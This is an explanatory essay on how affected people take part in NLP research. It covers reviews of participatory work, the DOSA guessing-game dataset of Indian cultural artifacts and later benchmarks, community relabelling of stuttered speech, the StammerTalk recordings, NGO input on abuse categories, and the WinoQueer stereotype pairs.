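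The 13% figure is more reliable than the 5%. Before dividing up the papers, the three coders independently read the same 25, and the reviewers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Agreement was high on whether teachers were present (0.79 to 0.84), but only 0.52 to 0.61 on the grades of inclusion and on how seriously papers dealt with risks. Readers can usually tell whether a paper involved teachers, but papers often say too little about whether those teachers influenced anything.

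Sixty-three papers mentioned teachers when explaining why the research was worth doing, most often as people whose work is costly or whose workload automation should reduce. In some of these papers, the researchers did not consult teachers, involve them in the evaluation or name them among those who would benefit. A teacher might agree that marking takes too long but still want help with something else, or want to keep the marking because it shows her what her pupils have misunderstood.

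Reuse is less concentrated in education than in counterspeech. The 204 papers used 284 different datasets, and the three most popular accounted for 12.9% of all uses of public datasets. Public data makes results easier to check, but researchers who reuse an existing dataset cannot give teachers a say in how it was built.

Counterspeech and education may not be typical of NLP. Both have organised groups that researchers could approach, such as charities and schools, so participation may well be more common there than in subfields like parsing, where it is harder to say who is affected. It may be more common still in work on endangered languages. Averaging these reviews therefore wouldn't give a figure for the whole field.

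### How much power do participants have in HCI?

HCI researchers have used participatory methods for decades, but we cannot infer from this how much influence participants have when the system is an AI. The best-known count is by Delgado and colleagues, who searched leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS and the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library, which includes the main HCI conferences. They kept 80 papers that described using participatory techniques to design an AI system. The sample therefore extends beyond HCI and includes only projects that involved people.

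All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, for example by helping to design how a system explains its outputs. Eight (10%) involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. The same number gave them input on the model itself, such as which features it used or how high a score had to be before it flagged a case. Eighteen projects (23%) met the same people more than once, and three kept community members involved throughout.

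Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. One practitioner from industry described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". In the other six, the researchers built relationships with a community and relied on its members to help decide who should take part.

In *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) searched ten conferences and journals in HCI and neighbouring fields for articles published between January 2019 and July 2025. An article had to contain the phrase "participatory AI" and mention both design and justice in its abstract. The search returned 202 articles, and screening reduced them to 26.

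Ten of the 26 articles mainly offer theory or methods, including essays and position papers with no participants. In one of these, Sloane and colleagues argue that participation is not a design fix. Researchers and participants exchange information that guides the design in ten articles, while only five attempt or argue for an equal partnership between them. Participants rarely came from community-run organisations, which Lupetti and colleagues consider essential because such organisations can contest or refuse a project.

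Lupetti and colleagues also recorded when participation took place, dividing the life of an AI system into four phases: defining the problem, developing the dataset, designing and training the model, and deploying and monitoring the system. Eighteen articles focused on defining the problem, four on deployment and monitoring, four on the whole process, and none on developing the dataset.

This suggests that HCI and NLP researchers tend to involve affected people at different stages. An HCI researcher might invite a disabled user to a workshop about what an abuse filter should do, or ask her to try the finished product. An NLP researcher might pay her to label posts. She could do all three without getting to say which labels there should be. If so, participatory dataset-building is rare in NLP partly because HCI has no established routine for it that NLP researchers could copy.

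The evidence for this is thin, because 26 articles are few and the search favoured a particular vocabulary. A team that worked with a community on a speech corpus might well not use the word "justice" in its paper, and the search could then have missed it.

### What a comparison of the counts supports

The table expresses the main results as shares of all the papers in each review.

| Review | Papers and how the reviewers chose them | Affected people took part | They had a say in the design |
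|---|---|---|---|
| Caselli and colleagues | 100 search results for "community" in the ACL Anthology | 9 (9%) | None |
| Dinkar and colleagues | 74 publications on counterspeech | 10 at most (14%) | None in the "collaborate" or "own" modes |
| Gaudeau and colleagues | 204 papers on education | 26 with teachers (13%) | About 10 at most (5%) |
| Delgado and colleagues | 80 papers on AI projects with participatory methods | All, by selection | 8 on the system's purpose (10%) |
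| Lupetti and colleagues | 26 articles on participatory AI and justice | Not all, since some are essays | 5 attempt or argue for equal partnership (19%) |

The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable because they are shares of different things. The two NLP subfield reviews measured how many papers on a topic involved anyone. Delgado and colleagues started with papers that already involved people and assessed how much those people could decide. Their 10% would have been smaller if they had included every AI paper at the same conferences. Among NLP papers that involve teachers, the share that gave them a say in design could be as high as a third.

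None of these reviews measures what share of all HCI papers involve users. The view that HCI is far ahead of NLP rests on its history, training and standard methods. HCI researchers very probably do talk to the people they design for far more often, but the counts are much weaker evidence that they are also far more willing to let those people make decisions once they involve them. In both fields, researchers usually decide the purpose of a project before they involve anyone else.

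Published papers may also understate how much participation took place, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues warned about annotation. Authors who write for a conference that rewards better scores have little reason to describe at length how a community meeting changed their labels. Researchers can also overstate participation by calling one round of feedback "co-design". Literature reviewers who code these papers see only what the authors chose to report.

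### Participation outside the ACL's conferences

Two of the three NLP counts drew only on the ACL Anthology, so they could have missed participatory work that appeared elsewhere. The paper by Diddee and her co-authors on language technology for social good is an example of NLP research at a conference outside the ACL.

LeFevre and colleagues found that less than 5% of NLP papers on social good since 2020 appeared at ACL conferences or in closely related venues. They assembled 309,208 papers that databases associate with NLP and used a classifier to find those relevant to the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include health, education and reduced inequality. Among people with at least three papers at ACL events, the share of papers that addressed these goals was about three times higher outside the ACL's venues than inside them.

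The 5% is less striking because ACL and related venues account for only 19% of the papers in the collection. Most work on any topic would therefore appear elsewhere. The collection is also loosely defined. It includes papers tagged in a database with concepts as general as "machine learning", and one of the two papers that the study uses to illustrate its method applies AI to radiology and dermatology. The classifier agreed with human judges on 77.5% of 200 test papers, which is good enough for broad trends but not for precise shares.

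More than half of the papers in health and social science journals addressed a social goal. In computer science venues outside the ACL, the share was 10% for papers by ACL authors and 16.9% for the rest, much as in the ACL's own venues. Health and social science journals are therefore probably a better place to start looking for participatory NLP than other computing conferences.

LeFevre and colleagues classified papers by topic, not method, so it is uncertain how much of the work they counted was participatory. For example, a hospital that runs a program over its patients' records is doing NLP for health, but it may never have consulted patients about the work. The study also mentions participatory engagement among the socially useful activities that published papers may fail to capture.

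Dinkar and colleagues searched a bibliography covering all of computer science for work on counterspeech and still found at most ten publications with any participation. They deliberately excluded social science that did not deal with NLP methods, so they would have missed, for example, a project in which a charity and a sociologist wrote replies to hateful posts together but never trained a model on them.

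## How can a community's knowledge be turned into a dataset?

*DOSA*, published in 2024 by Agrima Seth, Sanchit Ahuja, Kalika Bali and Sunayana Sitaram, points out that NLP lacks participatory methods and uses such methods to build a dataset. It contains 615 "social artifacts" from 18 Indian states, though later papers usually describe it as covering 19 subcultures. The artifacts are objects, foods, festivals and places that matter to people in those states. The dataset also includes descriptions of the artifacts from people who know them.

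The team asked people because large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn mostly from text on the web, and some communities have put little of their knowledge online. A test made from web pages is unlikely to reveal this gap, because it will tend to leave out the same things as the training data.

### An open survey and a guessing game

The researchers first ran a survey with Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people for small data tasks, often on a smartphone. In *Karya is creating ethical AI datasets and lifting rural Indians from poverty*, Bali puts Karya's pay for rural workers at 20 times the minimum wage. At least five people from each state named things that mattered in their culture. The question was open, so respondents could mention things the researchers had never heard of. The survey produced 267 items.

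Names alone are of little use for testing a model, and people asked to describe a familiar thing often say too little. Someone from Kerala might describe the Kasavu sari as "a traditional garment for women", which fits hundreds of garments. The researchers needed details that would let one person from Kerala recognise what another was describing.

To get these details, they adapted Taboo, a party game in which one player describes a word without saying it and the other tries to guess it. They paired players from the same state. One gave up to five clues about an item, and the other had two guesses.

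A community's knowledge can be collected through a game with a purpose, which produces useful data as people play. An early example was Verbosity, which Luis von Ahn, Mihir Kedia and Manuel Blum presented in 2006. One player gave facts about a secret word for the other to guess, and the facts went into a collection of common-sense knowledge. Maji, Kumar and colleagues (2025) note in *SANSKRITI* that such games have been effective at drawing out knowledge that people have but don't usually put into words.

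Here is an invented round with two players from Tamil Nadu, in which the item is Pallanguzhi, a traditional board game. The first player says that her grandmother taught it to her, that it takes two people, and that they used to play it on the floor in the afternoon. Her partner wrongly guesses carrom. She adds that the wooden board has two rows of hollows and that players move cowrie shells from one hollow to the next. He then guesses Pallanguzhi, and the round ends after five clues and two guesses.

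The test for language models copied this set-up. In the invented example, the prompt would tell the model that it was playing a guessing game about something well known in Tamil Nadu, list the five clues and ask for the object's name. If the first answer was wrong, the model would get one more try. The model took the place of the second player, who had grown up in the state.

A correct guess by the human partner shows that a second person from the state knows the item and that the clues are good enough to identify it. An annotator's approval of a written description is weaker evidence, because a description can be true without identifying the item. A wrong guess is harder to interpret, since the item may be obscure or the clues may be poor.

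### What people remembered after playing

The remaining 348 items, more than half of the dataset, came from conversations after the game. Playing had probably jogged people's memories. Someone who has just described her grandmother's board game can more easily think of other things from the same house than someone facing an empty box in a survey.

These items came up after the guessing was over, though, so no partner had shown that their descriptions were sufficient. This matters for interpreting the model results, because the models did much worse on these items.

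### How the models of the time performed

The researchers tested four models that were popular at the time: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2 and Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. All four are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. The researchers reported that the models' ability to identify the items varied significantly between states.

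GPT-4's scores for the individual states add up to about 153 correct answers on the 267 survey items (57%). It answered about 99 of the 348 items from the conversations correctly (28%).

One explanation is that the survey captured famous things, which websites also describe, while the conversations reached knowledge that is harder to find online. That would support the researchers' reason for talking to people. Another explanation is that the weaker checking let through vaguer descriptions, in which case a person from the same state might also have failed to guess the items. Giving the 348 descriptions to new players from each state and counting how many items they identified would separate the two explanations.

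### How much can twelve items show?

DOSA has 12 survey items for Bihar, a state of more than 100 million people. GPT-4 identified six of them (0.50) and PaLM 2 identified nine (0.75), but 12 items are too few to conclude that PaLM 2 knew Bihar better.

The usual way to express the uncertainty of such a score is a 95% confidence interval. If p is the score and n the number of items, a simple version is:

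p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For GPT-4, the simple formula gives 0.50 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 / 12), or about 0.22 to 0.78, but it is unreliable for so few items. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 0.25 to 0.75 for GPT-4 and 0.47 to 0.91 for PaLM 2, so the two intervals overlap substantially.

Both models answered the same 12 questions, so we can also compare them question by question. The evidence for PaLM 2 is strongest if it correctly answered every question GPT-4 did, plus three more. If the two models were equally good, each question on which they differed would be like a coin toss, and three tosses all come out the same way a quarter of the time. If they differed on more than three questions, the evidence for PaLM 2 would be even weaker.

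The same problem affects comparisons between states, which have about 15 survey items each on average. If GPT-4 had the same 57% chance of identifying an item from any of the 18 states, luck alone would still produce a gap of roughly 45 percentage points between its best state and its worst.

The drop after the game is much better supported because it draws on all the states. The difference between 57% and 28% has a 95% interval of about 21 to 36 points. The true interval is somewhat wider because items from the same conversation are not independent, but chance in the choice of items is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

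A benchmark needs 96 items to measure a score of around 50% to within 10 points. Measuring each of 18 states that precisely would take 1,728 items, nearly three times as many as DOSA has. Even then, the 10-point margin would account only for chance in which items were collected, and wouldn't correct for asking the wrong people.

Other tests of Indian culture have the same weakness. *Through the Prism of Culture* (2025) examined models' understanding of Indian subcultures with 12 case studies on caste, kinship, marriage and religion. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right answer in 10 of them, but in only six when the researchers paraphrased the prompts.

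### Do newer models know more?

Researchers have tended to build new benchmarks instead of running DOSA's game again, so there is no direct measure of progress since 2024. A new run would also be hard to interpret, because the dataset has been public for more than two years and newer models may have been trained on its answers.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 87% on *SANSKRITI*, a benchmark of 21,853 multiple-choice questions on all of India's states and territories. It is much easier than DOSA, because random guessing can get a quarter of the answers right and the questions come from websites such as Wikipedia, the *Times of India* and a travel guide. Models did worse on questions about Bihar, Jharkhand and north-eastern states such as Sikkim and Tripura than on questions about Delhi and Maharashtra. This pattern is more reliable than the variation in DOSA, because *SANSKRITI* has hundreds of questions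 for each state.

The task is much harder when the model must produce the name itself. In *VIRAASAT*, Surana, Maji and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,218 questions that each require two steps. For example, one question asks for a fermented sweet from the state where people wear the Garad sari, so the model has to identify the state as West Bengal and then name mishti doi. Gemini 2.0 Flash identified the right state for 82% of the questions but got both the state and the answer right for only 31%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini got both right for 33%.

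The lowest scores come from INDICA, a benchmark built by Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) in *Common to Whom?*. Its questions are about everyday customs, such as what people give to new parents. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave fully correct answers to between 13.4% and 20.9% of questions about particular regions. The marking was strict. An answer that included the right custom but added something missing from the answer key counted as only partly correct. In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude, 89 were marked down only for such additions. If partly correct answers earn half a point, all eight models score about 50%.

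INDICA also shows that when a question didn't mention a region, the models favoured the customs of central and northern India and neglected those of the east and west. Madhusudan and colleagues attribute this partly to the amount of Hindi text and media on the web, an explanation that fits DOSA's argument about missing knowledge.

OpenAI hired 261 experts, including a Telugu screenwriter and a chess grandmaster, who helped create the 2,278 questions in 12 languages that make up its IndQA benchmark. According to *Introducing IndQA* (2025), the company kept only questions that most of its own strongest models had failed, so a low score doesn't show how often a model would fail on ordinary questions. On the cultural part of *Inspect India Evals* (2026), from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, the best of five downloadable models scored 60%, but that part covers law and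 policy as well as customs.

Models released within about two years of one another scored between 13% and 87%, a range that reflects the tests at least as much as the models. Across the tests, models handled well-documented facts much better than local detail. Companies have since replaced most of these models with stronger ones, so the exact figures are dated.

### What did it cost?

The researchers paid each of the 260 participants 500 rupees, for a total of about 130,000 rupees, or roughly 1,570 US dollars at the exchange rate of early 2024. This is a small sum for a research project, about 211 rupees (two and a half dollars) for each of the 615 items.

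The time required was a more serious burden. Each of the 54 games lasted 60 to 90 minutes, so one researcher watching all of them would have spent 54 to 81 hours. That is 9 to 14 minutes of observation for each of the 348 items that came out of the conversations. It excludes the time spent finding players, matching them by state, scheduling games, writing up notes and removing duplicates.

*SANSKRITI* shows how much cheaper it is to work from websites. Its annotators received $1.20 for writing ten questions and $0.60 for checking ten. If they checked every question once, the benchmark cost about $3,930, or 18 cents per question. A DOSA item cost around 14 times as much.

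*SANSKRITI* also shows that a paper's account of its own methods can be inconsistent. Its review of earlier work praises participatory research, cites *DOSA*, and states that the *SANSKRITI* team collected items using surveys and a version of Taboo. The section on how the team made the dataset mentions neither method, and instead describes 40 annotators who wrote questions from text they found on six websites.

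### Could the team have used the web instead?

Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) thought DOSA covered too little of Indian culture. For *DIWALI*, they collected 8,817 items from all 36 states and territories by prompting GPT-4o, having it search the web, and looking through official culture and tourism sites. One of the researchers then checked every item. To collect as many items with DOSA's method, at the same rate, a team would have to pay participants almost 1.9 million rupees and watch games for about 770 to 1,160 hours, or five to seven months of full-time work.

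But the two methods find different things. Sahoo and colleagues dropped any item whose web link was missing or broken, then checked the rest against another source, usually a government site. This protects against errors, but it also removes anything that people know but nobody has written up online, which is what DOSA was designed to find.

Sahoo and colleagues compared the two lists by having models rewrite American school maths problems for Indian readers and counting how many of the new names, foods and places appeared on each list. With instructions in English, 60.5% of the replacements by Llama 3.1 8B exactly matched an item in DIWALI, while 0.7% matched one in DOSA.

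DIWALI is clearly the better tool for checking such replacements. But it is 14 times as long, and it includes common personal names and the names of states, which are what a model tends to swap when it moves a maths problem to India. Both DIWALI and the models also draw heavily on the web, so we would expect them to overlap. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about which list is closer to what people in a given state care about.

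Surana and colleagues criticize DOSA for being mostly handmade, which limits how far it can grow. They generated questions automatically from a database of more than 700 items. But 13 students had to assemble the database, and people had to correct the questions because neither fixed rules nor language models could reliably choose clues that were informative without giving the answer away. DOSA's players had chosen such clues as part of the game.

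### Which decisions did participants make?

The table sets out who decided what in DOSA, and what participants might have wanted to change.

| Decision | Who made it | What participants might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| To collect social artifacts | Researchers | They might have preferred a test on health or farming advice |
| To divide people by state | Researchers | Some might have chosen a language, tribe, caste or district |
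| To work in English | Researchers | Many would describe family customs more fully in their first language |
| Which items to name | Participants | |
| Which clues to give | Participants, up to five per item | They might have wanted to add a song, a recipe or a photograph |
| Whether a description works | The guessing partner, for items in the game | |
| How to test and score models | Researchers | They might have rejected answers that are correct but insulting |

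This is the "include" mode of the four modes of participation. Participants supplied the dataset's content and decided what was important enough to go into it, which is a good deal more than labelling posts with somebody else's categories. But the researchers recruited them individually for their knowledge and kept control of the overall design. The procedure gave participants no way to change the topic or decide what would happen to the dataset afterwards. Microsoft, where Bali and Sitaram work, lists the repository with the code for the experiments.

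Two later projects changed who made some of these decisions. In Bhat, Hamna and colleagues' *Samiksha*, a larger project that also involved Bali, Sitaram and Karya, the team interviewed civil society organisations to find out which topics a test should cover. Paid native speakers of 11 languages then wrote over 23,000 questions that people might really ask. In one, a patient can't speak freely because her gynaecologist tells her mother everything, and she wants to change doctors without making it awkward. A list of festivals and foods would not have led to that question. The organisations influenced the topics and the scoring criteria, but the four areas of health, law, education and finance were already seen as priorities for AI in India.

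Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, let participants help define what makes a good image. In hour-long online workshops, residents of Kerala and Tamil Nadu discussed how pictures should show objects such as the Kasavu sari and the Pallanguzhi, and the researchers turned their views into criteria for scoring AI-generated images. Members of the research team who came from each state chose the objects, whereas DOSA's participants chose the objects themselves but had no comparable role in the scoring.

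### Is a state the right unit?

Johnson and colleagues also organised their work by state, because neighbouring Indian states often have different languages, scripts and festivals. People in Tamil Nadu may well not know the Chundan Vallam, the long snake boat that crews race in Kerala. If DOSA had paired players from the two states, many rounds would have failed even with good clues.

However, people in the same state may share less than the label suggests. Sahoo and colleagues mention that Assam is home to the Bodo, Rabha and Karbi, who have their own languages and customs, but still label everything from the state as Assam. If DOSA's five or so respondents from a state all belonged to its largest group, the dataset would present that group's culture as the state's. The game could make this worse, because a partner from the majority probably won't guess an item that only a minority knows.

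Madhusudan and colleagues had a similar problem with larger regions. They asked five people in each of five regions the same 611 questions and accepted an answer for a region only if at least four of the five agreed. People in the east agreed least often, on 276 of the 515 questions kept in the benchmark, which left that region with the most missing answers. The researchers suspect this is because the east is more varied than the other regions.

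Some items belong to several states, which Surana and colleagues list as a limitation of their own benchmark. DOSA's test gives the model one state for each item, so a model that has learned a lot about a sweet but links it to a neighbouring state might answer wrongly.

### Whose knowledge did DOSA collect?

Karya can reach people in villages, but the researchers also recruited through universities and among acquaintances. This is a practical way to find pairs from the same state who have more than an hour to spare, but it favours students and graduates who speak English, use the internet and know somebody connected to a research laboratory. Much of what they know is probably online already, because people like them write a large share of what is there. Recruiting this way works against DOSA's aim of capturing knowledge from communities that the web leaves out.

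Acquaintances may also give clues that depend on shared memories. If two friends from Odisha both remember a particular wedding, one can mention the wedding as a clue for a dish, and the other will guess at once. The round succeeds, but the clue is no use to anyone else in Odisha, let alone to a model. Pairing strangers would avoid this, but finding and scheduling them would take more work.

Working in English narrows the group further and makes answers harder to score. Names of foods and festivals often have several English spellings, so someone has to decide whether to accept "bati" for "baati". A bigger problem is losing people who would have had to translate their memories to take part, or who could not take part at all. INDICA and VIRAASAT are in English too. INDICA's participants came from Prolific, an online research platform, and Madhusudan and colleagues admit that this may favour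 English speakers with good internet access.

None of this makes the 615 items wrong, since a grandmother's board game matters to the person who named it whether or not that person went to university. Johnson and colleagues treat their participants as experts on their individual experience, not as representatives of everyone in Kerala or Tamil Nadu, and DOSA's items are most convincing if we treat them the same way. If a model fails to recognise one of them, it lacks information about something people care about. But recognising all 12 items from Bihar shows only that the model's training covered what a handful of Biharis happened to mention, most of them reached through organisations and contacts the researchers already had.

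## What changes when affected people help define the harms and the labels?

DOSA's participants chose much of the dataset's content, but the researchers chose its categories. Categories matter most when they describe people. A label can misrepresent a pause for thought as a symptom, or a stalker's message as ordinary rudeness. In several recent projects, the people affected have helped write the labels or identify the harms.

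### Relabelling a dataset of stuttered speech

About 1% of people stutter. They may repeat a sound, draw one out, or block, meaning that no sound comes out. Speech recognition programs often fail on stuttered speech, partly because they were trained on fluent speech, so researchers have built datasets that mark where stuttering occurs.

*SEP-28k* (2021) introduced the largest public English dataset of stuttered speech, about 28,000 three-second clips cut from 23 hours of podcasts. Three annotators listened to each clip for five events: blocks, prolongations, sound repetitions, word repetitions and interjections such as "um". They were not clinicians and learned the task from written descriptions and examples. According to *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026), *SEP-28k* does not report whether any of them stuttered. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.62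 on word repetitions, 0.25 on blocks and 0.11 on prolongations.

For *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025), who both stutter, built a sample of 2,621 clips, preferring those on which all three annotators had agreed. A dataset team would normally trust such clips, but when Sridhar transcribed the sample, she changed the labels on 653, about a quarter. Mostly, the annotators had mistaken ordinary hesitation for stuttering. A long "ummmm" can be a stutter or the sound of someone thinking, and Sridhar told them apart by listening for a strained voice or a change in breathing or tempo.

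Tang and colleagues later counted the differences for each event, using the majority vote as the original label. The table combines their counts with the totals Sridhar and Wu report.

| Event | Clips with the original label | Labels Sridhar removed | Labels he added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolongation | 656 | 288 (44%) | 35 |
| Block | 584 | 251 (43%) | 67 |
| Sound repetition | 515 | 119 (23%) | 110 |
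| Word repetition | 483 | 88 (18%) | 55 |
| Interjection | 802 | 193 (24%) | 85 |

These percentages apply to the sample and not to the whole dataset, because Sridhar and Wu chose clips to get enough of each event. One person, who knew the original labels, did the relabelling, and nobody checked whether a second person who stutters would have made the same changes. The counts therefore show a large disagreement between one well-informed listener and the original annotators, but they don't show who was right about a given clip.

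Sridhar and Wu also added a type of harm. They ran the clips through OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, which sometimes invented words that nobody had said. Earlier research on aphasia, a language disorder, had sorted harmful inventions into types such as violent content and false claims of authority. Sridhar and Wu added a type they called degrading. When a speaker repeated a sound in "earth", for instance, Whisper produced a string of "oink". Someone who had never been mocked for stuttering might have counted that as random noise.

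### Writing the guidelines together

Tang and colleagues, with Wu as senior author, wanted guidelines that drew on this kind of knowledge from the start. Seven of the eight participants stutter. Of the eight, two were AI specialists who had annotated stuttered speech before, two were speech therapists, and four had recorded their own speech for a dataset the team was building.

The researchers first compared the two sets of labels described above, interviewed the AI specialists and drafted guidelines. In three workshops, the researchers and specialists annotated stuttered speech, compared their versions and revised the draft, although one specialist came to only one workshop. The therapists then annotated a ten-minute and a five-minute recording and discussed where their annotations differed. Finally, the four speakers reviewed annotations of their own speech in one-hour interviews.

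The participants kept all five original categories, which they thought struck a good balance between detail and usefulness. The definitions also changed little.

| Event | Original definition | Co-designed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Gasps for air or stuttered pauses | A blocking pause before or within a word |
| Prolongation | An elongated syllable | An elongated syllable |
| Sound repetition | Repeated syllables | A repeated sound, but not a whole one-syllable word |
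| Word repetition | Repeated words | A repeated word or phrase, including one-syllable words |
| Interjection | Filler words | Common filler words, or ones particular to the speaker |

The larger change was in how annotators should choose between the categories. In one recording, the speaker says "how" twice and draws out the second "h". An annotator going by the sound would mark a repetition and a prolongation. Sridhar, one of the two specialists, heard a block. He explained that a prolongation is like slowly pushing open a heavy door, while a block is like repeatedly bumping into a jammed door. The extra sounds came from the speaker's attempts to get past the block.

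Under the new guidelines, annotators therefore listen to breathing and airflow, can label several events in one word, and look at the whole sound wave. One therapist had noticed that the annotation software highlights only the stretches it detects as speech, so an annotator who plays just those can miss a quiet block. If developers also trim such silences from training data, a voice assistant may learn to treat silence as the end of a person's turn and interrupt people in the middle of a block.

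Participants sometimes heard different things. Sridhar used breathing as a clue, but Jia Bin, a therapist who stutters, advised against relying on it because people also change their breathing to avoid a stutter. Wu replied that hiding a stutter is still stuttering. In another recording, Sridhar heard a light block that Wu could not hear even after they replayed it. Wu proposed replacing the majority vote with a chain of reviewers, each revising the previous person's labels. This stops two inexperienced annotators from outvoting an experienced one, but it gives the last reviewer a lot of power and hides disagreement unless the team keeps every version.

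One of the four speakers, Tatianna, agreed that a passage sounded like repetition but said that she sounds that way when she has a block. Two others noticed small interjections that the annotators had missed. If the label is meant to describe what the speaker experienced, other people who stutter can also get it wrong, and only the speaker can correct them.

The speakers generally liked the labels, and one called them a big improvement on earlier datasets. But Tang and colleagues did not test whether the new guidelines raise agreement or help a speech recognition program. The study also isn't independent support for the relabelling, because Sridhar made the new labels, gave one of the interviews about them and then helped write the guidelines, and Wu was an author of both papers.

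### A stuttering community records itself

StammerTalk, an online community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter, began as a podcast in 2020 and has no budget or paid staff. In *I Want to Publicize My Stutter*, Li and Wu (2024) trace the community's dataset to a chat in December 2022 between its core team and one of the two researchers.

*Towards Fair and Inclusive Speech Recognition for Stuttering* (Li and Wu, 2024) describes how two volunteers who stutter held video calls with 70 other people who stutter during 2023. Each participant talked with a volunteer for about half an hour, then read out a list of 200 voice commands, and received 100 yuan. People stutter differently depending on whom they are talking to, so a conversation captures stuttering that a monologue for a machine would miss. Many participants found it a rare pleasure to talk with another person who stutters. On average,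 participants spoke for longer in the conversation than when reading the commands. The recordings contain about 50 hours of speech from 72 people, with 28,310 labelled events.

The community took its five event types from the English podcast dataset but did not count fillers that blend naturally into speech as stuttering. Interjections make up 25% of the events in its conversations, compared with 35% in the podcasts, and Li and Wu think the narrower definition may be one reason. The languages and settings also differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap the definition explains.

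The second decision was to write down every repeated word and sound. Other datasets had left stuttering out of their transcripts or replaced it with a placeholder. StammerTalk wanted transcripts to show how its members speak.

This decision changes what counts as an accurate program. Li and Wu tested a 2023 version of Whisper on the conversations and compared its output with both a smoothed and a verbatim transcript. For the most severe stuttering, it got 19.5% of characters wrong against the smoothed transcript and 31.3% against the verbatim one. Most of the errors in the verbatim comparison were omissions, because Whisper had left out the stuttering.

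The evidence that Whisper is less accurate for people who stutter is weaker than Li and Wu suggest. They call its error rates significantly higher than the published rates for Mandarin, but one published rate is 12.8%, and Whisper's rate for people who stuttered mildly was only 10.7%. The published rates also come from other recordings, and StammerTalk did not record fluent speakers for comparison. The rise in errors from mild to severe stuttering within the dataset is better evidence, although the severe group for conversation had only seven people.

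The recordings have also helped to improve speech recognition. In *AS-70*, Gong, Xue and colleagues (2024) released 48.8 hours of them for research and reported that models such as Whisper did significantly better on stuttered speech after further training on this data. *Our Collective Voices*, a 2025 paper on the same dataset, reports that further training can reduce models' bias towards fluent speech.

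The results for voice commands may have been inflated. Participants read from a list of common commands, so the same sentence could appear in both the training and test data, and a model could memorise it instead of learning to recognise stuttered speech. *Findings of the 2024 Mandarin Stuttering Event Detection and Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) explains that the organisers of a later competition split the data again to prevent this.

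Members of the community had unequal influence on the project. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation*, praise it but point out that its core team designed it separately from the people who supplied the speech. Two professional annotators who do not stutter produced the first labels. Volunteers trained the annotators, and Rong Gong, a leader of StammerTalk who stutters, checked all their work. The organisers thus controlled the labels, while most of the 70 other speakers contributed recordings after the plan was complete.

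### What charities want to know about an abusive post

In the Scottish project Equally Safe Online, NGO staff helped to draw up categories of online gender-based violence. Wilson and colleagues contrast it with a 2021 dataset of abuse in conversations with chatbots. That dataset's creators took their categories entirely from earlier NLP research and recruited people to apply them. Three NGOs helped to develop the funding proposal for Equally Safe Online, and more joined later. At first only the heads of the organisations took part, and junior staff joined the sessions afterwards.

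Wilson and colleagues believe that the resulting taxonomy is closer to what the organisations need. They may well be right, but they were judging their own project, and they describe how the categories were developed without listing them alongside the old ones. After two years the project had not finished a dataset or run any experiments, so it did not yet have data that could show whether the taxonomy was better. This was partly because overstretched charities had to postpone meetings.

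Dinkar and colleagues describe in more detail what such organisations would change. They held focus groups with five British NGOs, ranging from a national coalition that lobbies the government to a small rural centre whose young activists had survived gender-based violence. Participants looked at real hateful posts, mostly from X, and discussed how best to answer them.

Before discussing what to write, the participants asked when the post had appeared, because replying to an old post can bring it new attention. They also asked how many people had seen it, how many followers its author had and whether the author knew the target.

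Suppose three people write "Get back to the kitchen" under a councillor's video. One has 200,000 followers, another is a boy of 15 with 40 followers, and the third is her former husband, who has also posted her address. A dataset that contains only text and labels would include the same sentence three times. Participants from two of the NGOs would answer the first person with sarcasm and the boy with a question that makes him think. A witty reply to her former husband would not address the danger, and the councillor may need legal advice or protection.

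None of the counterspeech datasets that Dinkar and colleagues reviewed records this kind of information, or distinguishes harassment by one person from "dogpiling", in which many people attack someone at once. As far as the researchers know, none of them records whether a reply addresses the attacker, the target or the bystanders. One NGO suggested addressing all three in a single reply, by shutting down the attacker, offering help to the target and informing everyone else. Some charities, however, forbid staff to engage with attackers at all.

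The groups also disagreed about automated replies. The young activists all wanted such replies to be recognisable as automated, and rejected a female persona because they expected people to take it less seriously. Some thought attackers would find a male persona more credible, while others wanted a genderless persona.

Dinkar and colleagues sort the missing information by who could provide it. Software can collect dates, views and follower counts. Annotators with some training can mark the kind of abuse and the people involved. Identifying illegal language or suitable local help requires the organisations themselves. This division is practical because an overstretched charity could explain once why follower counts matter and save its later meetings for questions that only it can answer.

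More context also brings new risks. A record of how an attacker knows his target could help strangers identify her, so a dataset team would have to decide with the organisations whether to publish it. Dinkar and colleagues did not test whether replies work better when the writer has the extra information, and all five NGOs work on gender-based violence. Abercrombie and Konstas worked on both this study and Equally Safe Online, so the two do not provide independent evidence.

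### Stereotypes named by the people they target

Participants can also decide what a test of bias should look for. CrowS-Pairs, a 2020 benchmark, asked crowdworkers to write sentences that expressed stereotypes in nine categories, including sexual orientation. The writers did not have to belong to the group they wrote about. *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Chang and colleagues, 2023) instead surveyed LGBTQ+ people about the harmful stereotypes they had encountered and turned their answers into pairs of sentences.

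The sentences in a pair differ only in the identity they mention. An invented pair might be "Sam is bisexual and can't be faithful" and "Sam is straight and can't be faithful". The stereotype is about bisexual people, so a model that finds the first sentence more probable than the second has reproduced it. The score is the percentage of pairs in which this happens:

score = 100 × (pairs in which the stereotypical sentence is more probable) / (all pairs)

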